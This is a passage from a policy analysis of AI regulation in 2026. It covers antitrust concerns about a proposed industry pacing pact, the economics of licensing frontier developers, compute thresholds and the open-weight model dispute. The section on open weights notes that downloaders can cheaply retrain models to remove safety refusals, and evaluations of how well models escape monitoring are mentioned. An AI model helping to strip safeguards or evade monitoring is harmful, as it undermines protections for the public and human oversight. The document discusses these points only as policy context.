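Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit sales or competition so that they all earn more. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

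Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside the antitrust laws. He was open to regulation, having co-written the 2023 framework for licensing developers. Under a licence, officials would decide when a model was safe enough to release, and a court could review their decision, whereas a pacing agreement would leave the decision to the companies.

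Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, relying on public statements by the companies' executives. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. The complaint also cites OpenAI's policy chief, who said that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. It contains no internal documents. It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but an agreement can break antitrust law even if everyone who made it was sincere.

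Amodei's own essay supports part of the charge. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and an agreement removes that risk. Cartels work this way, but competitors would also need such an agreement to solve a real safety problem that none of them could solve alone without losing customers. The two cases differ in whether the public gains more from the added safety than it loses from slower progress, which can't be determined from the companies' motives.

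The proposed group would also have made a weak cartel. An outsider who keeps improving can take the members' customers, and Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join one. Chinese developers would have been outside it too. The members would need a government to bind the companies that refused to join, and Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators. Trump asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that could drive them into bankruptcy. One answer, from Stigler's theory, is that a company that is ahead may gain from a rule that slows everyone.

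Anthropic's best reply to the charge of regulatory capture was to slow down first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that wanted only a cartel would have waited for its rivals to commit themselves.

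The delay is weak evidence, though, because it was short and smaller-scale research continued. It is also no reply to critics who accept that Amodei means what he says. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that his concern was genuine but questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

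In the same essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. A speed limit that held every developer to the same rate of improvement would preserve Anthropic's lead, while one that applied only to the most advanced models would give rivals a chance to catch up.

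### Which kind of capture?

The record supports corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened, more than the kind in which they use rules to keep competitors out. Four of the five companies repeatedly asked for weaker or fewer rules, and most of the early election money backed the same cause. The experts Wei interviewed were also mainly worried about weak regulation. Anthropic is an exception, and since June 2026 its proposals have been close enough to licensing for the critics' theory to apply.

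But the companies have not always got the weak rules they asked for. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though his stated objection was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. The Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and California, New York and Illinois later passed AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, which gave the companies part of what they wanted. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts of the European code of practice became weaker until its protections for human rights were optional. The companies helped draft it, but so did governments that wanted to attract AI investment.

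The dispute over pacing also ended, for now, in light rules. On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Industry pressure could explain this outcome, but so could the president, who had opposed regulation from the start.

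The companies' requests are therefore weaker evidence against licensing than critics often assume. A licence could still protect incumbents that lobbied against it, as Peltzman's point about the cost of drug approval implies. But critics have to show this from what the licence would cost and whom it would cover.

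## Would a licence entrench the leading AI developers?

A licence would make it more expensive to start a rival to the leading companies. Suppose a newcomer expects its business to be worth V once it can sell its model, and has to spend K on chips, staff and training to get that far. Without a licence, it enters the market if

V > K

With a licence it also pays F, the cost of compliance, and loses D, the cost of waiting for approval. It then enters only if

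V > K + F + D

The licence keeps out only the firms whose V lies between K and K + F + D. Firms with a lower V would have stayed out anyway, and firms with a higher V still enter. The harm to competition therefore depends on how many firms are in that range and how much their rivalry would have been worth.

The table applies the condition to two imaginary newcomers, and all its figures are invented. The small developer's compliance cost covers ten specialists at $400,000 each and $1 million of outside testing.

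| Illustrative figures, in millions of dollars | Small developer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up cost, K | 20 | 2,000 |
| Compliance cost, F | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of delay, D | 5 | 100 |
| V needed without a licence | more than 20 | more than 2,000 |
| V needed with a licence | more than 30 | more than 2,120 |
| Increase | 50% | 6% |
| Expected value, V | 25 | 2,500 |
| Result | Stays out | Enters |

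The frontier developer pays twelve times as much for its licence as the small developer, but the licence barely affects the frontier developer's decision. Peltzman made this point about drug approval, and according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), David Sacks applied it to AI on 30 November.

The example assumes that the small developer needs a licence, but most proposals would set a threshold that exempts small developers. It also holds V constant. In practice, a licence that kept some firms out would raise V for the rest by reducing competition.

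### Delay, discretion and borrowed standards

Delay costs more in AI than in most licensed industries because models go out of date quickly. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. If the income a model can still earn shrinks at the same rate, a three-month review reduces the model's value by 23 percent. An 18-day review, as long as the Commerce Department's restriction on Fable in June 2026, reduces it by about 5 percent.

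An incumbent loses this money too, but it can keep selling its previous model while it waits, whereas a newcomer with only one product must pay salaries without any income from sales.

A deadline for the regulator's decision limits the damage. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse a new drug, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. After its first serious mistake, an AI agency could come under similar pressure to take longer.

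The condition also assumes that every applicant gets a licence. If the regulator approves only a share p of applications, and a refused company loses everything it has spent, the newcomer enters only if

pV > K + F + D

With p at 80 percent, the small developer in the table would need a V of more than $37.5 million, and the frontier developer would need more than $2.65 billion. The frontier developer expected only $2.5 billion, so it now stays out. It could easily afford the licence, but the expected return is too low to justify a one-in-five chance of losing $2 billion.

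The regulator's discretion is a bigger obstacle than the cost of compliance for anyone trying to compete at the frontier. An incumbent that has already taken several models through the process can better predict the outcome, and the officials know its staff. Investors may reasonably think it more likely to get a licence than a newcomer with an equally safe model.

The timing of the decision matters because a company refused before training begins keeps the $2 billion and loses only F and D. The frontier developer would then need a V of just over $2.15 billion, and it would enter. The training authorisation in *Certified Safe* comes before training, but the regulator could still refuse the finished model.

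Standards can favour incumbents even when officials apply them impartially. Regulators who know less than the companies will tend to base the standards on what the best-known companies already do. Those companies then have almost no additional compliance cost, while a newcomer has to build the same procedures from nothing. For example, Anthropic has already agreed to the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed, and it can spread the cost over thousands of times more revenue than a start-up with its first few customers.

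Written standards can also help newcomers. A company that can read exactly what it must prove doesn't need a former official to explain it, and it can copy the safety plans its larger rivals have had to publish.

### A limit on the number of licences

A numerical cap works differently from these costs because entry depends only on whether a place is free. If the law allows five frontier developers and five companies hold the licences, a newcomer with a V of $10 billion and a K of $2 billion cannot enter, and could not even if V were ten times higher. A capable journeyman in 1637 had the same problem while all twenty places for master printers were full.

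If holders can sell their licences, V matters again, because a newcomer can pay one of them to leave. New York City capped the number of taxis in 1937, and by 2014 the right to operate one was selling for more than $1 million. A newcomer who could run a taxi more profitably than the current owner could still buy in, but the owner received the money only for having been there earlier.

The main proposals of 2023 did not limit the number of developer licences, but a cap could still arise unintentionally if the licensing agency had too few staff. If it could finish ten reviews a year but received fifteen applications, fifty would be waiting after ten years, and its rule for choosing which to review first would matter more than its safety standards. Sacks was referring to this kind of queue when he compared the agency to the offices that issue driving licences.

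### What would compliance cost?

The best available figures are for lighter rules than a developer licence. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, a team led by Andrea Renda estimated that a quality-management system for high-risk AI would cost a company between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule, which it never put into effect, requiring developers of the largest models to report regularly on their training, safety tests and security. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would be $1 million a year.

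Both figures are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, which *Certified Safe* put at more than $100 million in 2024 and expected to reach $1 billion by 2027. The strongest reply to the argument about fixed costs is that a company that can raise $1 billion for a training run can also pay a few million for paperwork.

But paperwork would be the cheaper part of complying with a licence. Neither estimate includes experiments to show that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, or the security needed to stop a foreign government from stealing it. Those could cost many times more. Leading companies already pay for some of both, so a licence might add little to their costs but a great deal to a newcomer's. Even a very low F would not reduce the cost of delay or the risk of refusal.

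Governments can also charge small companies less. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review an application for a new drug with clinical data, but a company with fewer than 500 employees can have the fee waived for its first application. The waiver helps, though the clinical trials usually cost far more than the fee. An AI agency could go further by running the tests itself at public expense, which would remove much of F for a small developer. This would reduce D only if the agency had enough staff to run the tests promptly.

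### Evidence from privacy law and medicine

No country has licensed frontier developers, so the closest measurements come from other industries. Two of the best-known studies are about the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded across the whole market by the end of 2018,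 but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

The GDPR did not require suppliers to get approval, yet many websites cut back on them before regulators had punished anyone. Website owners were choosing whom to trust, knowing they might be held responsible for a supplier's mistakes. Businesses that buy AI might likewise prefer a famous company, with or without a licence. A licence could even help a small developer by giving nervous customers an official reason to trust it. The Johnson study cannot test this, since the GDPR gave small suppliers no equivalent of a licence.

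In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new apps entering. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to enter, they estimated that GDPR would reduce the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

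These effects are large for a law that required no licence, and the entry condition may explain why. One person can write an app in a few weeks, so K is very small, and a huge number of apps earn barely more than they cost. Even a modest F would therefore leave many of them earning between K and K + F + D. Frontier AI has very few potential entrants, each with an enormous K, so these percentages would be a poor forecast of how licensing would affect entry there. The app study is a better guide to the effects of a licence covering the thousands of small companies that adapt existing models.

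Medical regulation is closer to a developer licence because the product cannot go on sale until officials approve it. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA rules severely reduced research productivity at smaller American drug companies. Productivity fell much less at the largest companies, and the sales they gained from weaker competition outweighed the loss.

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern studied high-risk medical devices, which also need FDA approval. The first company to bring out a new type of device spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the second. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first with a new type, as one would expect if they found the delay harder to afford. The newness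 of the technology explained little of the extra review time, but reviews became much shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device.

Stern's result suggests that much of the delay came from officials who had not yet decided what to ask for. An AI agency would start out undecided about every kind of model. The leading companies would probably apply first and so face the longest reviews, while later entrants might benefit from the standards that emerged. In this respect, licensing could work against the leaders.

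Compliance costs should matter less in AI than in medicine, and delay should matter more. Drug trials take years and need human volunteers, so the cost of compliance, F, is probably much higher for a drug than it would be for a model. But a drug company's patent protects its income for years after approval, whereas an AI developer may have only months before a better model appears.

### Is AI a natural monopoly anyway?

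All this would matter less if the market were going to end up with one or two companies whatever the government did. Some legal scholars and economists think it might, because AI resembles a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. In symbols, if C is the cost of producing a quantity, and the market's total demand Q is split between two firms as Q1 and Q2, then

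C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Railways are the usual example of a natural monopoly, since a second line between two towns doubles the cost of track without doubling the number of passengers. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Goldstein and Salib mainly set out to answer, argue that AI has the same cost structure. Training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the company with the most users has the lowest average cost. Those users also supply data that improve the model, which brings in more users.

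Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They add a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 to about $5 billion for running OpenAI's models, and compare the total with expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On these numbers, several companies could pay for training and still make money.

The comparison is too generous because it leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the research that made the training run possible. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies were operating at a loss, which they attribute mainly to investment in growth. They may be right, but a newcomer would need investors willing to bear the same losses.

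Their market evidence is better. In 2017 Google had more money and computing power than any start-up, and had just invented the type of neural network that modern language models depend on, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its best public model in early 2025, and $1.25 for a more capable one that August. A company with secure market power would have had little reason to cut its price so much.

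They also doubt that user data gives the leaders much protection. Developers now improve models largely by setting them problems whose answers a computer can check, so progress depends more on designing good problems than on having many customers.

Their argument for licensing omits its most important part, which concerns fast followers, companies that match the leaders several months later at a fraction of the cost. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and was the best language model of 2023. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek released a better model whose final training run cost just over $5 million. Critics have pointed out that this figure excludes earlier research, but so does the figure for GPT-4. If followers keep arriving this quickly, a leader can charge a high price only for what its newest model can do that theirs can't.

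Followers are also the firms that a licence is most likely to exclude. They offer what was new six months ago, often very cheaply or free, so their V may be only slightly higher than their K. A three-month review would make a follower's model nine months old instead of six when it reached customers. So a licence that covered followers could raise prices without deterring any company from trying to become the next OpenAI.

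Goldstein and Salib think some market power is useful, because a company that expects to profit from being first has a reason to invest. They suggest the present arrangement, with about four leaders and many followers close behind, may be near the best balance. If they are right, a licence that slowed the followers would upset that balance in the leaders' favour.

The followers could also fall behind without any licence. Falling training costs help them only if they know the methods that made training cheaper, and the leaders keep many of theirs secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes his company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. He also expects AI to do more of the research that improves training methods, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company that kept the best AI research assistant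 to itself might then pull steadily ahead. This is a better reason to worry about concentration than the comparison with railways.

### Do compute thresholds protect small firms?

Supporters of licensing usually reply that a licence would apply only above a compute threshold, which small companies and most followers would never reach. DeepSeek's model gives a rough idea of the cost of reaching one. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At DeepSeek's price per operation, a run of 10^25 operations would cost between $15 million and $20 million, and a run of 10^26 between $150 million and $200 million.

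A threshold of 10^26 would therefore exempt nearly every start-up. One of 10^25 would not, because many venture-funded companies can raise $20 million.

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that weaken the case for the higher threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stated that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) noted that some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid progress in training methods.

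Kaplan's statement covers only one company, and "most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. Sacks's figure of nearly 10^27 for the leading models may be true of other companies or of the largest models.

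Even so, a licence required only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed most of the year's models from one of the three leading American developers. It would still have spared small firms, so the threshold answers the objection about competition. But it doesn't secure both competition and safety, because it also exempts much of what the licence is supposed to examine.

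A threshold based only on computation can favour the leaders. A newcomer that doesn't know Anthropic's methods may need several times as much computation to build an equally capable model. The newcomer would then need a licence for a model no more dangerous than one Anthropic could release without permission.

Anthropic would lower the compute threshold and add a financial one. In 2025, its *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested limiting transparency rules to the largest developers, for example those with annual revenue of about $100 million or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion. Anthropic then supported California's SB 53, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic 2026) proposed covering companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations *and* either earn more than $500 million a year from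 AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The table applies three possible rules to three imaginary developers.

| Illustrative developer | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^25 and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficient incumbent:** 5 × 10^25 operations, $10 billion revenue | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| **Inefficient newcomer:** 2 × 10^26 operations, $50 million revenue, $400 million research budget | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
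| **Start-up:** 2 × 10^25 operations, $20 million revenue, $60 million research budget | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

The first rule covers only the newcomer, which is almost the opposite of what a licence is for. The second covers everyone, and the third covers the incumbent but not its two rivals.

Sacks attacked the lower threshold in October, when a draft bill based on Anthropic's ideas was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This would be a fair criticism of the second rule, since computing gets cheaper every year and more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations. It is much weaker against the third, because a company with revenue of $500 million could pay the $20 million compliance cost in the first example with 4 percent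 of that revenue.

McCandlish said the lower compute threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because its efficient training had kept more of its models below 10^26. Outsiders cannot check this while other companies keep their compute figures secret. But since 2025 Anthropic has raised its suggested revenue limit fivefold and lowered the compute threshold, a change that covers more of its own models. Together, these changes do not look like an attempt to burden small rivals.

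A drawback of the financial test is that a small company could train a dangerous model without a licence. Anthropic's framework accepts that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Kaplan likewise wants finished models to be judged partly by what they can do and how well they can escape monitoring, with independent evaluators taking part.

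A capability threshold would measure danger better than a compute threshold, but it would protect small firms less. With a compute threshold, a developer knows before training whether it needs a licence. It has to build and test a model to find out whether the model has a dangerous capability, so even a company that turns out to be exempt has already paid part of F.

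## Would a licence shut out open-weight models?

Many licence conditions assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers, where it can watch users, correct faults and switch the model off. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy elsewhere, and the developer has no control over it. A developer can pay a high compliance cost if it expects to earn the money back, but an open-weight developer could not qualify for a licence that requires this control, even if the licence were free and issued within a day. In the entry condition pV > K + F + D, its p is zero, so the inequality fails however large V is.

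The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 shows the difference. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic could, however, switch off Fable and Mythos. A company that had already published its weights could have switched off only its own service.

### Five common conditions

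| Condition | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | The developer can meet it | It can retest the model, but cannot correct other people's copies |
| **Security of weights** | It can guard against theft | Impossible, since anyone can copy them |
| **Monitoring** | There are no outside users yet | Possible only on the developer's own service |
| **Recall or repair** | It can cancel the release | It can offer a corrected version, but nobody has to use it |
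| **Responsibility for modified versions** | It can test likely modifications | It cannot trace or control most of them |

An open-weight developer can submit a model to the same tests as anyone else, but the tests may be harder for that model to pass. A closed developer can put filters around its model to block dangerous requests, and a regulator can test the model and the filters together. Anyone who downloads open weights can leave the filters out and retrain the model to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing.

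A realistic test therefore has to measure what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards. A closed model could meet a standard that an open one with identical weights fails. That would be fair if the extra danger is real, but it means a rule with the same wording for all developers can end up stopping only those who release open weights.

Repeated tests raise another difficulty. In July 2026 Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). An open-weight developer could pay for those tests, but if a later one found a serious danger, the developer could do little except warn people.

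Security rules make sense during training, when a thief could otherwise steal an untested model. Anderljung and colleagues proposed them as a condition of a development licence, and an open-weight developer could comply. If the same rules continued to apply after release, they would in effect ban open weights.

A law could require companies that host open-weight models to monitor them for misuse. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI run these models for paying customers, as the Manhattan Institute points out. That requirement would not cover people who run a model on their own machines. The gap is narrower for the largest models because few people own enough hardware to run them, though a well-funded criminal group could rent it.

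A recall order has the same weakness. The developer can take down its own download page, but it can't delete the copies other people have already downloaded. California's legislators therefore limited the shutdown duty in SB 1047 to copies that the developer controlled. This made the duty possible to meet, but it left every other copy running.

Responsibility for modified versions is the most open-ended condition. Users can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without saying where it came from. A developer could not estimate its liability for all these versions, because it would depend on what strangers did later. The developer could more reasonably answer for modifications it should have expected, such as the removal of safeguards.

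### How drafting changes the result

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open-source models. Their developers do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and a developer based outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

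The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the notification and safety duties for such models apply even to open-source ones. So the exemption spares open-weight developers paperwork they could have done, but not the duties they may be unable to meet. The Act does not ban open release above the limit. A developer can follow the official code of practice or show that it has complied by other adequate means, but it has to persuade the Commission that it has dealt with risks it will no longer control after release.

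Some open-weight models below the limit don't qualify either. The law firm Slaughter and May says a model loses the exemption if its licence allows only non-commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to get further permission. The House committee found that newer licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which could disqualify those models.

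The EU sets a separate threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model. They take on a developer's duties only if their changes use more than one-third of the computation that went into the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, one-third is roughly the computation DeepSeek used for its whole $5 million training run. Most start-ups adapting a model would use far less.

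The rule protects small developers well, but computation is a poor measure of danger. Someone who spends $5,000 removing a model's safeguards uses about a thousandth of the computation that would make them responsible for the model, while a company that spends millions training the same model on Portuguese law might use enough to become responsible for it.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal of October 2026 would give companies a "safe harbour" from antitrust law, rather than from licensing or liability for harm. The leading laboratories want to cooperate on security and on preventing the copying of their models without breaking antitrust law. In exchange, companies that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

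This proposal would require testing before release, which an open-weight developer can do, and would make open release a condition of antitrust protection. The Institute argues that regular releases would let businesses plan around American models, whereas today's releases are voluntary one-offs. But a laboratory that did not want antitrust protection could ignore the offer. The leading laboratories do not release even their older models openly, partly because they fear distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The proposal would also not help an open-weight start-up that faced a separate licensing law. That law would need a clause ending the developer's duty to control copies once the model had passed a defined test.

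### The American dispute of 2026

In 2025, American officials considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). One option was to add Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American dealings with listed foreign organisations. Another was for security agencies to publish a warning. The White House also considered making American companies that hosted the models guarantee their security and pay for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these plans.

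Interest revived on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the gap between the best closed and open models had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that a British and American government test found K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at cyber tasks.

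Within days, people were arguing about how the government might discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Dean Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In a post that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *On Kimi K3*, Ball predicted that the administration would decide to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Agencies could warn of possible backdoors, for example, and the warnings "needn't be that well justified" to make regulated companies avoid the models. He added that too much of this risk would scare off the big cloud companies and send start-ups to less reputable hosts.

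David Sacks, still an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture to benefit his new employer. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that Ball then said he was not recommending poorly justified warnings. On 19 July Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

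The post mostly supports Ball. He was writing about what the administration would do, and said he himself might be content for models at K3's level to be open. But he also called the plan the administration's "best strategy" and explained how much pressure to apply, so Sacks's suspicion was understandable. Official warnings of this kind could be harder to resist than a licence, since a company can't apply for an exception to a rumour about backdoors or appeal against it in court.

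A forecast by one employee isn't evidence that OpenAI lobbied for anything. Axios reported a more serious allegation from an unnamed source close to the administration, who said leading laboratories or their allies approached officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If documents confirmed this, it would be the kind of evidence of intent and action that Carpenter and Moss ask for, but one anonymous source is not enough, especially when the administration is divided.

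On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter, though Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it. The signatories argued that open weights create competition among hosts, chip makers and application developers as well as model developers, and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier. They also conceded that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

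Many of the signatories had money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft charges customers for running open-weight models on its computers.

Google and OpenAI were not among the letter's first signatories. Masnick (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that news coverage focused on their absence, and both signed within days. Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX.

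The two companies that signed late committed themselves to very little, because a company can oppose "premature" restrictions and still support later ones. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI said it wanted open models within a national framework, but had not explained how that would work.

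Anthropic did not sign. In a statement it published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

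Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its point about competition. He objected to two of its safety claims: that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the matter.

Mike Masnick, who runs the website Techdirt, replied that Anthropic opposed a ban while trying to stop the practices that make open models good. In another Interconnects article, Lambert similarly called the campaign against distillation largely regulatory capture, because the only remedies on offer would greatly benefit the companies asking for them. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that benefit alone does not prove capture. Lambert also believed that distillation from American models had contributed little to K3. If so, a crackdown would harm open-weight developers less than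 Masnick feared, and would do less to preserve America's lead than Amodei hoped.

Compulsory testing matters more for the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei's proposal does not assume that open models are more dangerous, and he mentions research that might make them safer. But since June he had also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed the tests. If open models failed mainly because users can remove their safeguards, the policy would restrict the strongest open models without banning open models outright.

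In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release, rather than choosing a general ban. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Some experts thought this would give Chinese developers an advantage, because many of the best open models are Chinese.

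In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported. This was an official warning, as Ball had predicted, but it was about copying from American developers, whereas his example had been danger to American users.

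By mid-October the government had not added open-weight developers to the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that included limits on government purchasing and technical defences by American companies. A listing might not have achieved much. According to Just Security, the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf had built Zhipu's models into their products even though Zhipu was already on the Entity List.

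### Safety and competition

The safety case for restricting open weights begins with the fact that nobody can undo a release. If a closed model turns out to help attackers, its developer can block them, add a filter or withdraw the model, but once the weights are public the danger lasts until defences improve. A small chance of a very large harm can therefore justify more caution before publishing weights than before launching a closed service.

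By late 2026 this had become a present concern in computer security. The House committee reported that in September an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open-weight model able to build complete cyberattacks by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. NIST's assessment supports the concern but doesn't establish that the model equals Mythos Preview.

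Lambert, who opposes heavy restrictions, accepts part of this argument. He wrote in July that publishing Mythos's weights would have done relatively minor harm, but he expected later models to be more dangerous. He wants the best models released first under controlled access, and similar open-weight models released several months later, so that defenders have time to prepare. According to the committee's evidence, defenders had about five months with Mythos. That may be long enough to repair much important software, but Amodei points out that defending against a new virus could take years.

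The competition case for open weights is that they limit what closed developers can charge. Any company with enough servers can offer the same open model, so rival hosts push its price towards the cost of computing. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the ranking is weak evidence about the whole market. But a business that can do routine work with one of those models has less reason to pay a closed developer's price.

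Ball and Lambert agree that this competition leaves closed developers with less profit to invest in larger models. Ball worried about the lost investment. Lambert thought society would gain, because more businesses could adopt AI cheaply and the most powerful systems would arrive more slowly. If Lambert is right, open weights could serve one aim of people who want to slow frontier AI development.

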